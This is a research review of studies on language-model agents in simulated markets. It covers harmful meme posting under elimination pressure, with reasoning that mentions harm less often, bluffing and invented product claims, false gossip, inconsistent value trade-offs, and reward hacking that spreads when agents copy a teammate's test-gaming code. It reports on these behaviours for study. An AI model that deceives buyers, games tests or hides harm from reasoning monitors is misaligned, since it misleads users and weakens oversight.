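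Under ordinary conditions, an agent had to grow its balance from 15,000 to 25,000. Under pressure, its balance had already fallen below the starting amount, it had to reach 50,000, and the market would eliminate it if its balance fell to 10,000. The agent was also told that cautious play had caused its losses. The table gives results for seven of the ten models. The last two columns show how often an agent that chose a harmful meme had mentioned harm or risk in its written reasoning.

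| Model | Harmful choices, ordinary | Harmful choices, under pressure | Harm mentioned, ordinary | Harm mentioned, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 39% | 61% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 44% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% | 45% | 100% | 46% |
| Mistral Large | 38% | 55% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% | 58% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 90% | 27% | 19% |
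| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 85% | 29% | 39% |

Harmful choices rose in all ten models, by 14.83 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 19.3). OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5.1 and the Gemini 3 models, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems.

The two prompts differed in several ways. The ordinary one, for example, told the agent to balance karma against the risk of removal. Sakib and colleagues therefore tested the parts of the pressure separately on three models. Telling an agent to maximise karma aggressively didn't increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. A calmly worded elimination rule raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, although the confidence interval for the increase is 1 to 17 percentage points.

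The measure of whether an agent mentioned harm is crude. It is based on the presence of any of 30 words, including "offensive" and "harmful" but also "risk" and "removed", which may refer to the penalty rather than the people a meme hurts. In a more convincing test, models saw 92 of the memes outside the market and called 81 of them harmful. Inside the market and under pressure, they mentioned harm for only 49 of the same memes, so failure to recognise the harm can't explain most of the omissions. When three of the models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, they mentioned harm 12.6 points more often on average, but they also recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often. Someone who monitored these agents by reading their reasoning would have seen fewer warnings under pressure, when harmful choices were most common.

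Harmful memes also earned less on average than harmless ones. If b is a meme's basic popularity, a post in the right community earns 6b, but moderators have a 30% chance of removing a harmful post, in which case the agent loses 4b. A harmful meme is therefore worth 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b on average, compared with 6b for an equally popular harmless one. Harmful memes tended to be slightly more popular, but the best harmful option still earned an average of 2,854 points, against 5,425 for the best funny one. The agents knew the chance of removal but not these payoffs, so choosing a harmful meme doesn't by itself show whether an agent cared little about harm or wrongly expected the meme to earn far more than the alternatives.

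An agent that weighs harm against gain consistently should do less harm when it gains less from it. The four models that Sakib and colleagues tested followed this pattern only partly. Lowering the stated chance of removal from 30% to 20% increased harmful choices under pressure by 8 to 17 points, but raising the chance to 50% had no clear effect.

They also report that agents chose harmful memes in 63.3% of rounds after a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one, and conclude that removal doesn't deter harmful choices. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents that lose the most posts tend to choose harmful memes most often anyway, and they make up a large share of the rounds that follow a removal.

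### Bluffing about the lowest price

Honesty can cost money in ordinary haggling too. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over cheap groceries such as a bag of rice. The seller has a lowest acceptable price, the buyer has a highest, and these limits always leave room for a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both agents send a message and name a price. Once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price.

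The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B, and each bargained against a copy of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. GPT-5.2 also rated the agents from 0 to 4. On honesty about its own limit, an agent scored 0 for outright lies, 1 for misleading but technically true statements, and 2 for withholding information without lying. On credulity, an agent scored 2 if it assessed the other's claims critically and 3 if it tended to trust them.

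When the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only its own, the sellers' average honesty ranged from 1.04 to 1.25 across the five models, and the buyers' average credulity ranged from 2.25 to 2.58. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price".

The sellers gained little by misleading the buyer. They got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade, although economic theory predicts that the better-informed side will take most of them. Uninformed sellers did better, getting 62% to 68% when the buyer knew more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed agent's opening offer was beyond the other side's true limit, such as a bid below the lowest price the seller could accept. Informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

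Bluffing about one's lowest price is mild dishonesty that many people expect when they haggle, and it is less serious than hiding a faulty battery or inventing a claim about the product. The scores also depend on which model judges them, since other models ranked the experiments similarly but gave different absolute ratings.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B, another small model, for the money it made from bargaining. It became better at getting good deals but less honest, although it wasn't rewarded for lying. When they trained a buyer and a seller together, the two bargained aggressively, the results favoured the seller, and the total gain fell below that of the untrained agents. Every completed sale in this game produces its full gain, so the total can fall only when agents fail to make deals that would have benefited both.

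### The price of a user's time

A more direct way to look for a model's exchange rates is to offer it money and see when it accepts. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or reject payment for an inconvenience to the user. They varied the payment from 10 cents to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time.

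| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Electric shock at 50% of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
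| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

Newer models have since replaced all six. Differences between models don't show that any one model is inconsistent, just as people can value their time differently without being inconsistent. When the wording was fixed, most models switched fairly sharply from refusing to accepting as the payment rose, as they would if each had a stable price.

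But the price changed with the wording of the request. GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person. Llama's was €0.96 in English and over €1,000 in Chinese. Mixtral's price for delaying a meeting was €2.10 with a lawyer and €31.98 with a doctor. A higher price for delaying medical care may be sensible, but the difference between languages is hard to justify.

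Some answers don't fit any sensible price. Models sometimes turned down money that involved no inconvenience, even €1,000 for waiting zero minutes, and described the offer as suspicious. Some also tended to refuse round sums such as €10 and €100 while accepting amounts close to them.

Newer models are more consistent in some tasks, but they still don't assign consistent dollar values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described what a user wanted to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked for dollar values in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $180 for one hotel room and $150 for another, and both cost $120. If asked how much more the first room could cost before the user would be just as happy with the second, the model should answer $30.

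Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times, averaged the answers, and looked for the set of dollar values that best fitted the averages. They did this for nine combinations of a user's wishes with a choice of flights, apartments or hotels. For five of the models, no set of values could explain the averages in any of the nine combinations, and for the sixth, none could in four of them. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite options.

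Errors of that size matter more for some decisions than for others. The laptop seller would still give up $40 of profit to disclose the fault even if it underestimated its $95 price for honesty by 45%. Its choice between disclosing the fault and repairing the battery is much closer, so a smaller error could reverse it. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, and people may be just as inconsistent.

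### Exchange rates from forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's values form a single system, which asking for prices one at a time can't show. They did this by fitting a utility function to many of the model's choices. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which outcome the model preferred. The model could answer only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question several times, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

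Their fitting method treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If two outcomes have equal means, the model should choose each half the time. If the means are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, it should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the researchers then check the predictions on choices that they left out of the fitting.

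The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes produced circular preferences.

To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good and fitted a curve to the results:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the quantity, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are numbers fitted for each good. Suppose two goods both have a = 1, but b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, one unit of the first good has the same utility as ten units of the second. If a differs between the goods, the exchange rate changes with the quantity.

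With this method, GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. OpenAI has since replaced the model, but the result became a well-known warning that models might acquire unintended values.

### What happens when the question changes

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives with an added option to express indifference, and GPT-4o then valued the lives equally. The original method can register some indifference, because a model that answers "A" whichever order the options appear in scores 50%. But the method estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently the model chooses, so a slight preference that decides every answer looks strong.

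The original question also doesn't say that the people in the option not chosen will die. It asks only which of two states of the world the model would prefer, for example one in which some Americans survive an illness or one in which some Japanese people do. Stating that the others die cuts GPT-4o's exchange rate from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7. A model that read the original question as a choice between two pieces of good news may have judged which was more surprising or welcome, rather than whom to save.

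Forcing a model to choose can hide incomplete preferences in many other comparisons. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. They may have had preferences they didn't state, since developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides. But "it depends" is also a reasonable answer when the question doesn't specify what the lie or the loss of privacy would involve.

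A model can still favour some values fairly reliably. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three models tended to favour exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection, and about 92.5% of choices stayed the same when the options swapped places. These were forced choices too, and they show only which value a model tends to favour, not how much of one it would give up for the other.

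### From stated values to conduct

Even a utility function that predicts a model's answers may not predict its conduct. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the original finding of coherent answers replicated.

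They then gave each model writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant proposal, framed as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. AI judges compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the models' preferences had no clear effect on which entry won.

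The models could have done better work, since the essays they wrote when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make a strong effort beat essays written without the plea 76.8% of the time. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their essays beat those written for no particular cause only 40.5% of the time. The models therefore responded to an obvious harm, although their detailed rankings of outcomes made no difference. This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate effort in writing essays, but they might still affect a choice between two deals.

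Mahajan and colleagues compared how models ranked values when asked about them with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The match depended on whether the models could give neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to choose every time, and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral about its values but not in the dilemmas. When models could stay neutral in both, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Giving a model its own ranking of values as an instruction often made the match worse.

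Forced choices in a dilemma may be the better guide to how an agent behaves at work, because an agent that has to sell a laptop can't answer "it depends". But the meme experiment shows that these choices also vary with the situation. Models that called a meme harmful when they saw it on its own would still post it in the market, and they did so more often when an elimination rule threatened their survival. Even if a model can be sincere when it states its values in a calm conversation, it may weigh them differently on the job.

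On this evidence, language models have a value system only in a loose sense. They treat some things as better than others, and within one kind of question their answers can be very orderly. But the rates at which they trade one thing for another aren't stable, because they vary too much with the wording, the available answers and the pressure on the agent. Some of the evidence comes from models that have since been replaced, but Ford and colleagues found the same problem in much newer ones.

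This makes it harder to protect a buyer with a deposit. The $110 deposit on the workstation was enough only because the buyer knew the seller's price for honesty. If the seller is a language model whose price might be $95 in one conversation and close to zero in the next, a cautious buyer would have to ask for a deposit of $200, the full amount the seller could gain by hiding the fault.

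## Does having a reputation at stake make language-model agents behave better?

A reputation could partly replace a deposit if a seller that cheats loses business and changes its conduct as a result. Researchers have tested this by letting agents read records of their partners' past conduct. In some experiments nearly every agent then cooperated, but in others the records had little effect or even made cheating spread.

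### Four ways to make cooperation pay

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play four games in which each agent does better by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. The six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own points.

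One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the laptop seller's monthly exchange. Another was a trust game. In a third, three agents could contribute to a shared pool, but each was tempted not to. In the fourth, the traveller's dilemma, two agents each named a price from $2 to $5. Both received the lower price, and the agent that named it also took $2 from the other. If one agent named $5, the other earned $6 by naming $4 but only $5 by matching it, so each had a reason to undercut the other until both named $2.

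When agents met only once, the newer models almost always acted selfishly. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways:

- **Repeated play.** The same agents meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see the last three rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cheat gains 1 point now. If its partner then cheats for as long as the offence stays in view, the cheat loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points.
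- **Reputation.** Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent rounds. A fuller version of the record also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps an agent tell a cheat from someone who punished a cheat.
- **A mediator.** Agents may hand their decision to a program whose plan is public. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program might cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and cheat on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 2 points and staying out earns at most 1.
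- **A contract.** Agents agree on payments before they act. Suppose that whoever cooperates collects 1.5 points from the other. The payments cancel out if both cooperate, so each still gets 2. Cheating a cooperator now earns 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and cooperating with a cheat earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 instead of the 1 point for cheating back. Cooperation therefore pays better whatever the other agent does.

The agents wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves, then voted on them.

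Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish, rational agents can sustain full cooperation under each mechanism, as long as further rounds are likely enough in the repeated and reputation games. In every case, the agents cooperate until one departs from the plan, and then they all act selfishly. But it is also stable for everyone to cheat, as it was in the monthly exchange.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone acts selfishly and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

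| Mechanism | Average payoff | Payoff after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulated population in which users keep switching to whichever models score best. Cooperative agents disappear when there is no mechanism, while agents that fail to cooperate disappear under repeated play, a mediator or a contract. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't make this calculation for the reputation games, where partners change every round.

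Contracts and mediators probably did best because an agent can see immediately that cooperating benefits it. A good reputation helps an agent only if strangers read the record, interpret it correctly and respond to it. But contracts need someone to enforce the payments, and the experiment provided that enforcement at no charge.

### How agents read a stranger's record

The effect of reputation varied widely between the games. On the same scale, the simpler record raised the payoff from 0.09 to 0.67 in the trust game and from 0.10 to 0.41 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It did not help in the traveller's dilemma, where the payoff went from 0.06 to 0.04. Of the four games, the trust game is the most like an ordinary sale in which the buyer pays first, so the overall average of 0.32 may understate how much a record can help a marketplace.

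Agents in the reputation games punished bad records much more reliably than they rewarded good ones. When a partner had just cheated, they cheated it 80% to 100% of the time. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which gives an agent little reason to build a good reputation.

However, this comparison doesn't establish that the good record itself put the agents off, because partners lacked a record only in the first round, before anyone had cheated. An agent that met a cooperator later may have been reacting to its own earlier losses or to the general state of the group. Tewolde and colleagues also found that the agents' written reasoning in these games hardly ever mentioned returning a favour, while 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about what the other agent would do.

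Some results went against the theory. The fuller record, which should help agents judge one another fairly, led to less cooperation than the simpler one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation under reputation also tended to be higher when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. Each combination was run only three times, and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.09 points when the fuller record covered three rounds but 1.89 when it covered two, so the details of these results could easily change in a larger test.

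### Gossip in place of a list of actions

A record can also consist of what partners wrote about one another. In the main game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine agents play for 36 rounds. In each round, one agent can give up 1 point to give another 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. No pair meets twice, so a donor gains from helping only if later donors read the messages and treat it better. As in the theory of indirect reciprocity, cooperation can be stable if the discount factor is at least the cost of helping divided by its benefit, here 1/5. The researchers told the agents that the discount factor was 0.99.

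All nine agents in each group ran on the same model and were told to be self-interested and far-sighted. The table shows how often donors helped. Zhu and colleagues class the first four models in it as reasoning models and the others as chat models.

| Model | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
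| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

Gossip increased cooperation in every model when the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely. The game actually had to end, because nine agents can form only 36 different pairs, and an agent that knew the size of its group could have worked this out. When the researchers announced the final round in advance, the reasoning models almost stopped helping, as backward induction predicts for selfish agents, but GPT-4o mini kept helping.

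The wording of the record affected how much agents cooperated. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 and didn't tell the agents what the numbers meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the agents knew that 1 was good, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A message such as "John demonstrated excellent cooperation by donating generously" includes a judgement of the action, whereas agents reading the lists of past actions in *CoopEval* had to judge the actions themselves.

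That may explain part of the gap between the two studies, but Zhu and colleagues' game was also more favourable to gossip. The benefit of helping was five times its cost, compared with only twice its cost in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, who also gave the future less weight and mixed different models together. Zhu and colleagues also warned donors in the instructions that the message about them would be permanent and might affect how others treated them, so the agents didn't have to discover this themselves.

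Gossip also produced cooperation less reliably in a second game, where both agents in a pair chose at the same time. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning still cooperated every time, but Llama 4 Maverick cooperated in only 17% of cases.

Agents sometimes posted false messages. One based on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and one based on Qwen3 condemned a donor that had helped. Agents mostly kept cooperating despite such errors. The regular agents also kept cooperating in a test where two attackers always cheated, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience. A real attacker could cheaply create thousands of accounts on the ERC-8004 registry, which would make it harder to resist.

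### Model ability and incentives

The more capable agents in these two studies followed the incentives more closely, whether that made their behaviour better or worse. When a mediator was available, both Gemini agents and the Claude agent scored over 0.85 on Tewolde and colleagues' scale, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. GPT-4o sometimes recognised in its reasoning that delegating was the best action, but then chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". However, it was the most cooperative model when no mechanism rewarded cooperation.

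Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models were selfish when cooperation didn't benefit them and mostly cooperative when it did, which complicates a worry that reasoning makes models more selfish. Marketplace designers can steer such models more easily, but flaws in the reputation system also matter more. If the system rewards sellers for something other than good service, a capable agent will probably supply that instead.

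### A penalty for complaints

In the games so far, partners can observe each other's actions. The operator of a marketplace often can't tell whether a seller lied, and asking the seller to be honest may not help. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language-model merchants write listings for real products in competition with other sellers. The merchants knew only some of each product's true features. Under added competitive pressure, they invented claims at rates of 63% to 80%, even when told to be honest.

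The result is less surprising because the pressure came from further instructions. One version told merchants that their "only" objective was to beat competitors. The other told them to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could reasonably take to include the honesty instruction. Most rewordings of the honesty instruction made little difference, but one that warned of complaints and lost reputation reduced invention to 48% in GPT-4.1 mini and 43% in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

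Yang and colleagues' alternative is a penalty called CARP, which uses only buyers' complaints. After each round, the marketplace lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

D is the complaint rate, and τ is the rate the marketplace allows without penalty because some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The second part of the formula is the seller's excess complaints, or 0 if there are none. The seller's reputation, r, runs from 0 to 1. λ sets how much harsher the penalty becomes as reputation rises, and c sets the penalty's overall strength.

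Yang and colleagues used values of about 3.6 for λ and 0.075 for τ. Suppose that c is 0.5 and that 20% of buyers complain about a seller with a reputation of 0.8:

1. The excess complaint rate is 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125.
2. The multiplier for reputation is 1 + 3.6 × 0.8 = 3.88.
3. The penalty is 0.5 × 3.88 × 0.125, or about 0.24.

A rating of 80 out of 100 would fall to about 56, before the small recovery the marketplace adds each round. If the seller's reputation were only 0.2, the same complaints would lower it by 0.11. A seller with a 5% complaint rate would lose no reputation at either level.

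The formula penalizes trusted sellers more per complaint because its designers expect buyers to question those sellers' claims less. With λ at 3.6, it assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect rating. If trusted sellers' customers actually complain more readily because they expected better, the formula would punish those sellers too harshly.

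In the simulations, honest sellers kept all of their sales under CARP. They kept 96% under the Beta formula, 91% under a flat penalty of three times the complaint rate, and 89% under CARP without τ, the threshold below which complaints are forgiven. The threshold therefore protected honest sellers from mistaken complaints, as intended, but a liar who calculated perfectly could stay just below it and mislead about 2% of buyers without penalty. When the researchers told language models to try this, the models invented far too much and lost their reputations.

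### A reminder after the rating falls

Yang and colleagues then tested whether losing reputation led merchants to make up fewer claims. They told the merchants to maximise long-run sales and said that reputation affects sales, but didn't say that false claims would lower a merchant's reputation. They compared four groups over six rounds. Two groups received a neutral note asking them to review how they wrote their listings. The last group received a note called SPARC, which the program added only after a merchant's reputation had fallen.

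| Penalty | Added note | Effect on the rate of invented claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Starting point for comparison |
| None | Neutral | Almost no change |
| CARP | Neutral | Almost no further change |
| CARP | SPARC, kept in memory | 0.17 to 0.62 lower than with the neutral note and no penalty |

The penalty alone therefore hardly changed what merchants wrote. It could still protect buyers by reducing a dishonest seller's sales, but the study compared the different penalties only on merchants that also had SPARC, so it doesn't show how much protection CARP gives by itself. With SPARC, the rates for the two models that had invented most, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, fell to 0.16 and 0.20. The false claims came back if the note disappeared once the merchant's reputation recovered.

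The laptop seller's calculation assumed that an agent knows how each action will affect its rating. These merchants could see their reputation fall but apparently didn't connect the fall with their own claims. Even when their instructions included a reminder every round that unsupported claims cause complaints and lose sales, merchants often mentioned this in their reasoning, but their rate of invention stayed near 0.5.

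Yang and colleagues conclude that SPARC merchants became honest out of self-interest, not just because they were following an instruction, but the design doesn't fully support this. SPARC never mentions honesty, but it includes a statement that the merchant's last change is hurting it, followed by the order "Reverse that specific change this round." The neutral note contains no such order. The merchants may have responded to the lost sales, to the order, or to both. A clearer test would report the fall in reputation and let the merchant decide how to respond.

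### When the record rewards cheating

Agents can use a shared record to see what others do as well as who can be trusted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer needed to pass the test.

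Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a later experiment, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

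Cheating can spread in this way because the record gives an agent both a working method and a sign that the method is acceptable. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated. Rejection may have deterred so few agents partly because the automatic check also rejected honest code, so an agent that expected rejection either way had nothing to lose by cheating.

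Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one labelled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents with no labels on any work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of the network was cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when they stayed silent.

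These agents had no reputation to protect, because cheating did not lose them future partners. In the gossip game, an agent that gave nothing could expect bad reviews and less help. Both groups could read about their peers' conduct, but selfishness appeared as a fault in the gossip, while cheating appeared as a success in Vaid's record. A marketplace that shows merchants their rivals' best-selling listings could have the same effect as Vaid's record if some of those listings contain false claims.

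The experiments were limited in that Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%.

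### Honest, self-interested or obedient?

An agent that values honesty should tell the truth even when lying would be rewarded and no instruction forbids it. A self-interested agent should change its conduct when the rewards change, and an obedient agent should change it when its instructions change. All three may behave identically when honesty is rewarded and the instructions require it, so an experiment has to vary the rewards and the instructions separately.

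Zhu and colleagues' reasoning models mostly behaved as self-interested agents would, because announcing the end of the game stopped them from cooperating. But the researchers had told them to be self-interested, as Tewolde and colleagues had told their agents, so both groups of agents were also following instructions. These studies show how language models act when told to pursue their own gain, and provide weaker evidence of how they would act with another goal.

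Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a market for expert services with GPT-5.1 agents, varying both the reputation system and the agents' goal. Each customer has a large or a small problem but can't tell which. One treatment costs the expert 6 points and solves either problem, while the other costs 2 and solves only the small one. An expert can cheat by giving too little treatment or too much, or by charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

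Over 16 rounds, letting customers recognise experts that had served them before had small, mixed effects. It often reduced undertreatment and overcharging but increased unnecessary treatment. The experts' goals mattered much more. Experts with no special goal or a selfish one continued to cheat, while those told to care about equal outcomes or everyone's total benefit rarely did.

This wasn't a strong test of reputation. Customers knew only about their own past dealings, and everyone knew that the market would close after round 16, so game theory predicts no benefit from reputation among selfish experts. The customers also chose mainly by price and gave little thought to what each expert stood to gain by cheating. Still, the result suggests that owners who want an honest agent should consider the goal they give it at least as carefully as its rating.

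Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to copy cheats is the behavior most likely to reflect something beyond self-interest, because its teammates' cheating had succeeded. It could also be obedience, since the instructions always included the rule against cheating. Vaid could distinguish the two explanations by removing the rule and checking whether the model still reported the faulty test. The answer matters to a buyer because, if the agent is only obedient, its owner can make it dishonest by changing a sentence in its instructions.

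### From simulated markets to deployed agents

In a simulation, the researchers decide how reputation works. In Yang and colleagues' market, a formula determines how often misled buyers complain and how much a low rating reduces sales. Real buyers may not notice a false claim for months, or may blame the delivery company. The simulation can show that CARP works if complaints follow the formula, but not that real buyers complain that way.

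The agents in these studies also couldn't escape a bad record by taking a new name or starting a fresh copy, so deployed agents that can do this might behave worse. But nobody in the studies could take an agent offline, sue its owner or refund a customer, and those possibilities might make deployed agents behave better. Many of the models are also out of date, and their successors may act differently, since the evidence shows that conduct varies greatly between models.

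Most of the games also keep the stakes roughly constant from round to round. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models a market in which an agent is entrusted with more as its reputation improves, and identifies conditions under which reputation alone can't keep the agent honest but financial penalties can help. So if an agent behaves well over 36 rounds worth a few points each, that is only weak evidence about how it would handle its first $10,000 order.

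Field evidence would have to come from agents that make real sales and can lose customers. The ERC-8004 registry can't provide it because so little of its feedback includes a reference to a payment. A marketplace could randomly delay the publication of ratings for some selling agents, then compare their refunds, disputes and listing accuracy with those of the other agents. It would need to tell the agents about the delay, since an agent that doesn't know its rating is hidden has no reason to act differently. It would also need to record each agent's model and instructions, because an owner who sees a rating fall may rewrite the instructions, and any improvement could then come from the owner's response to reputation rather than the agent's.
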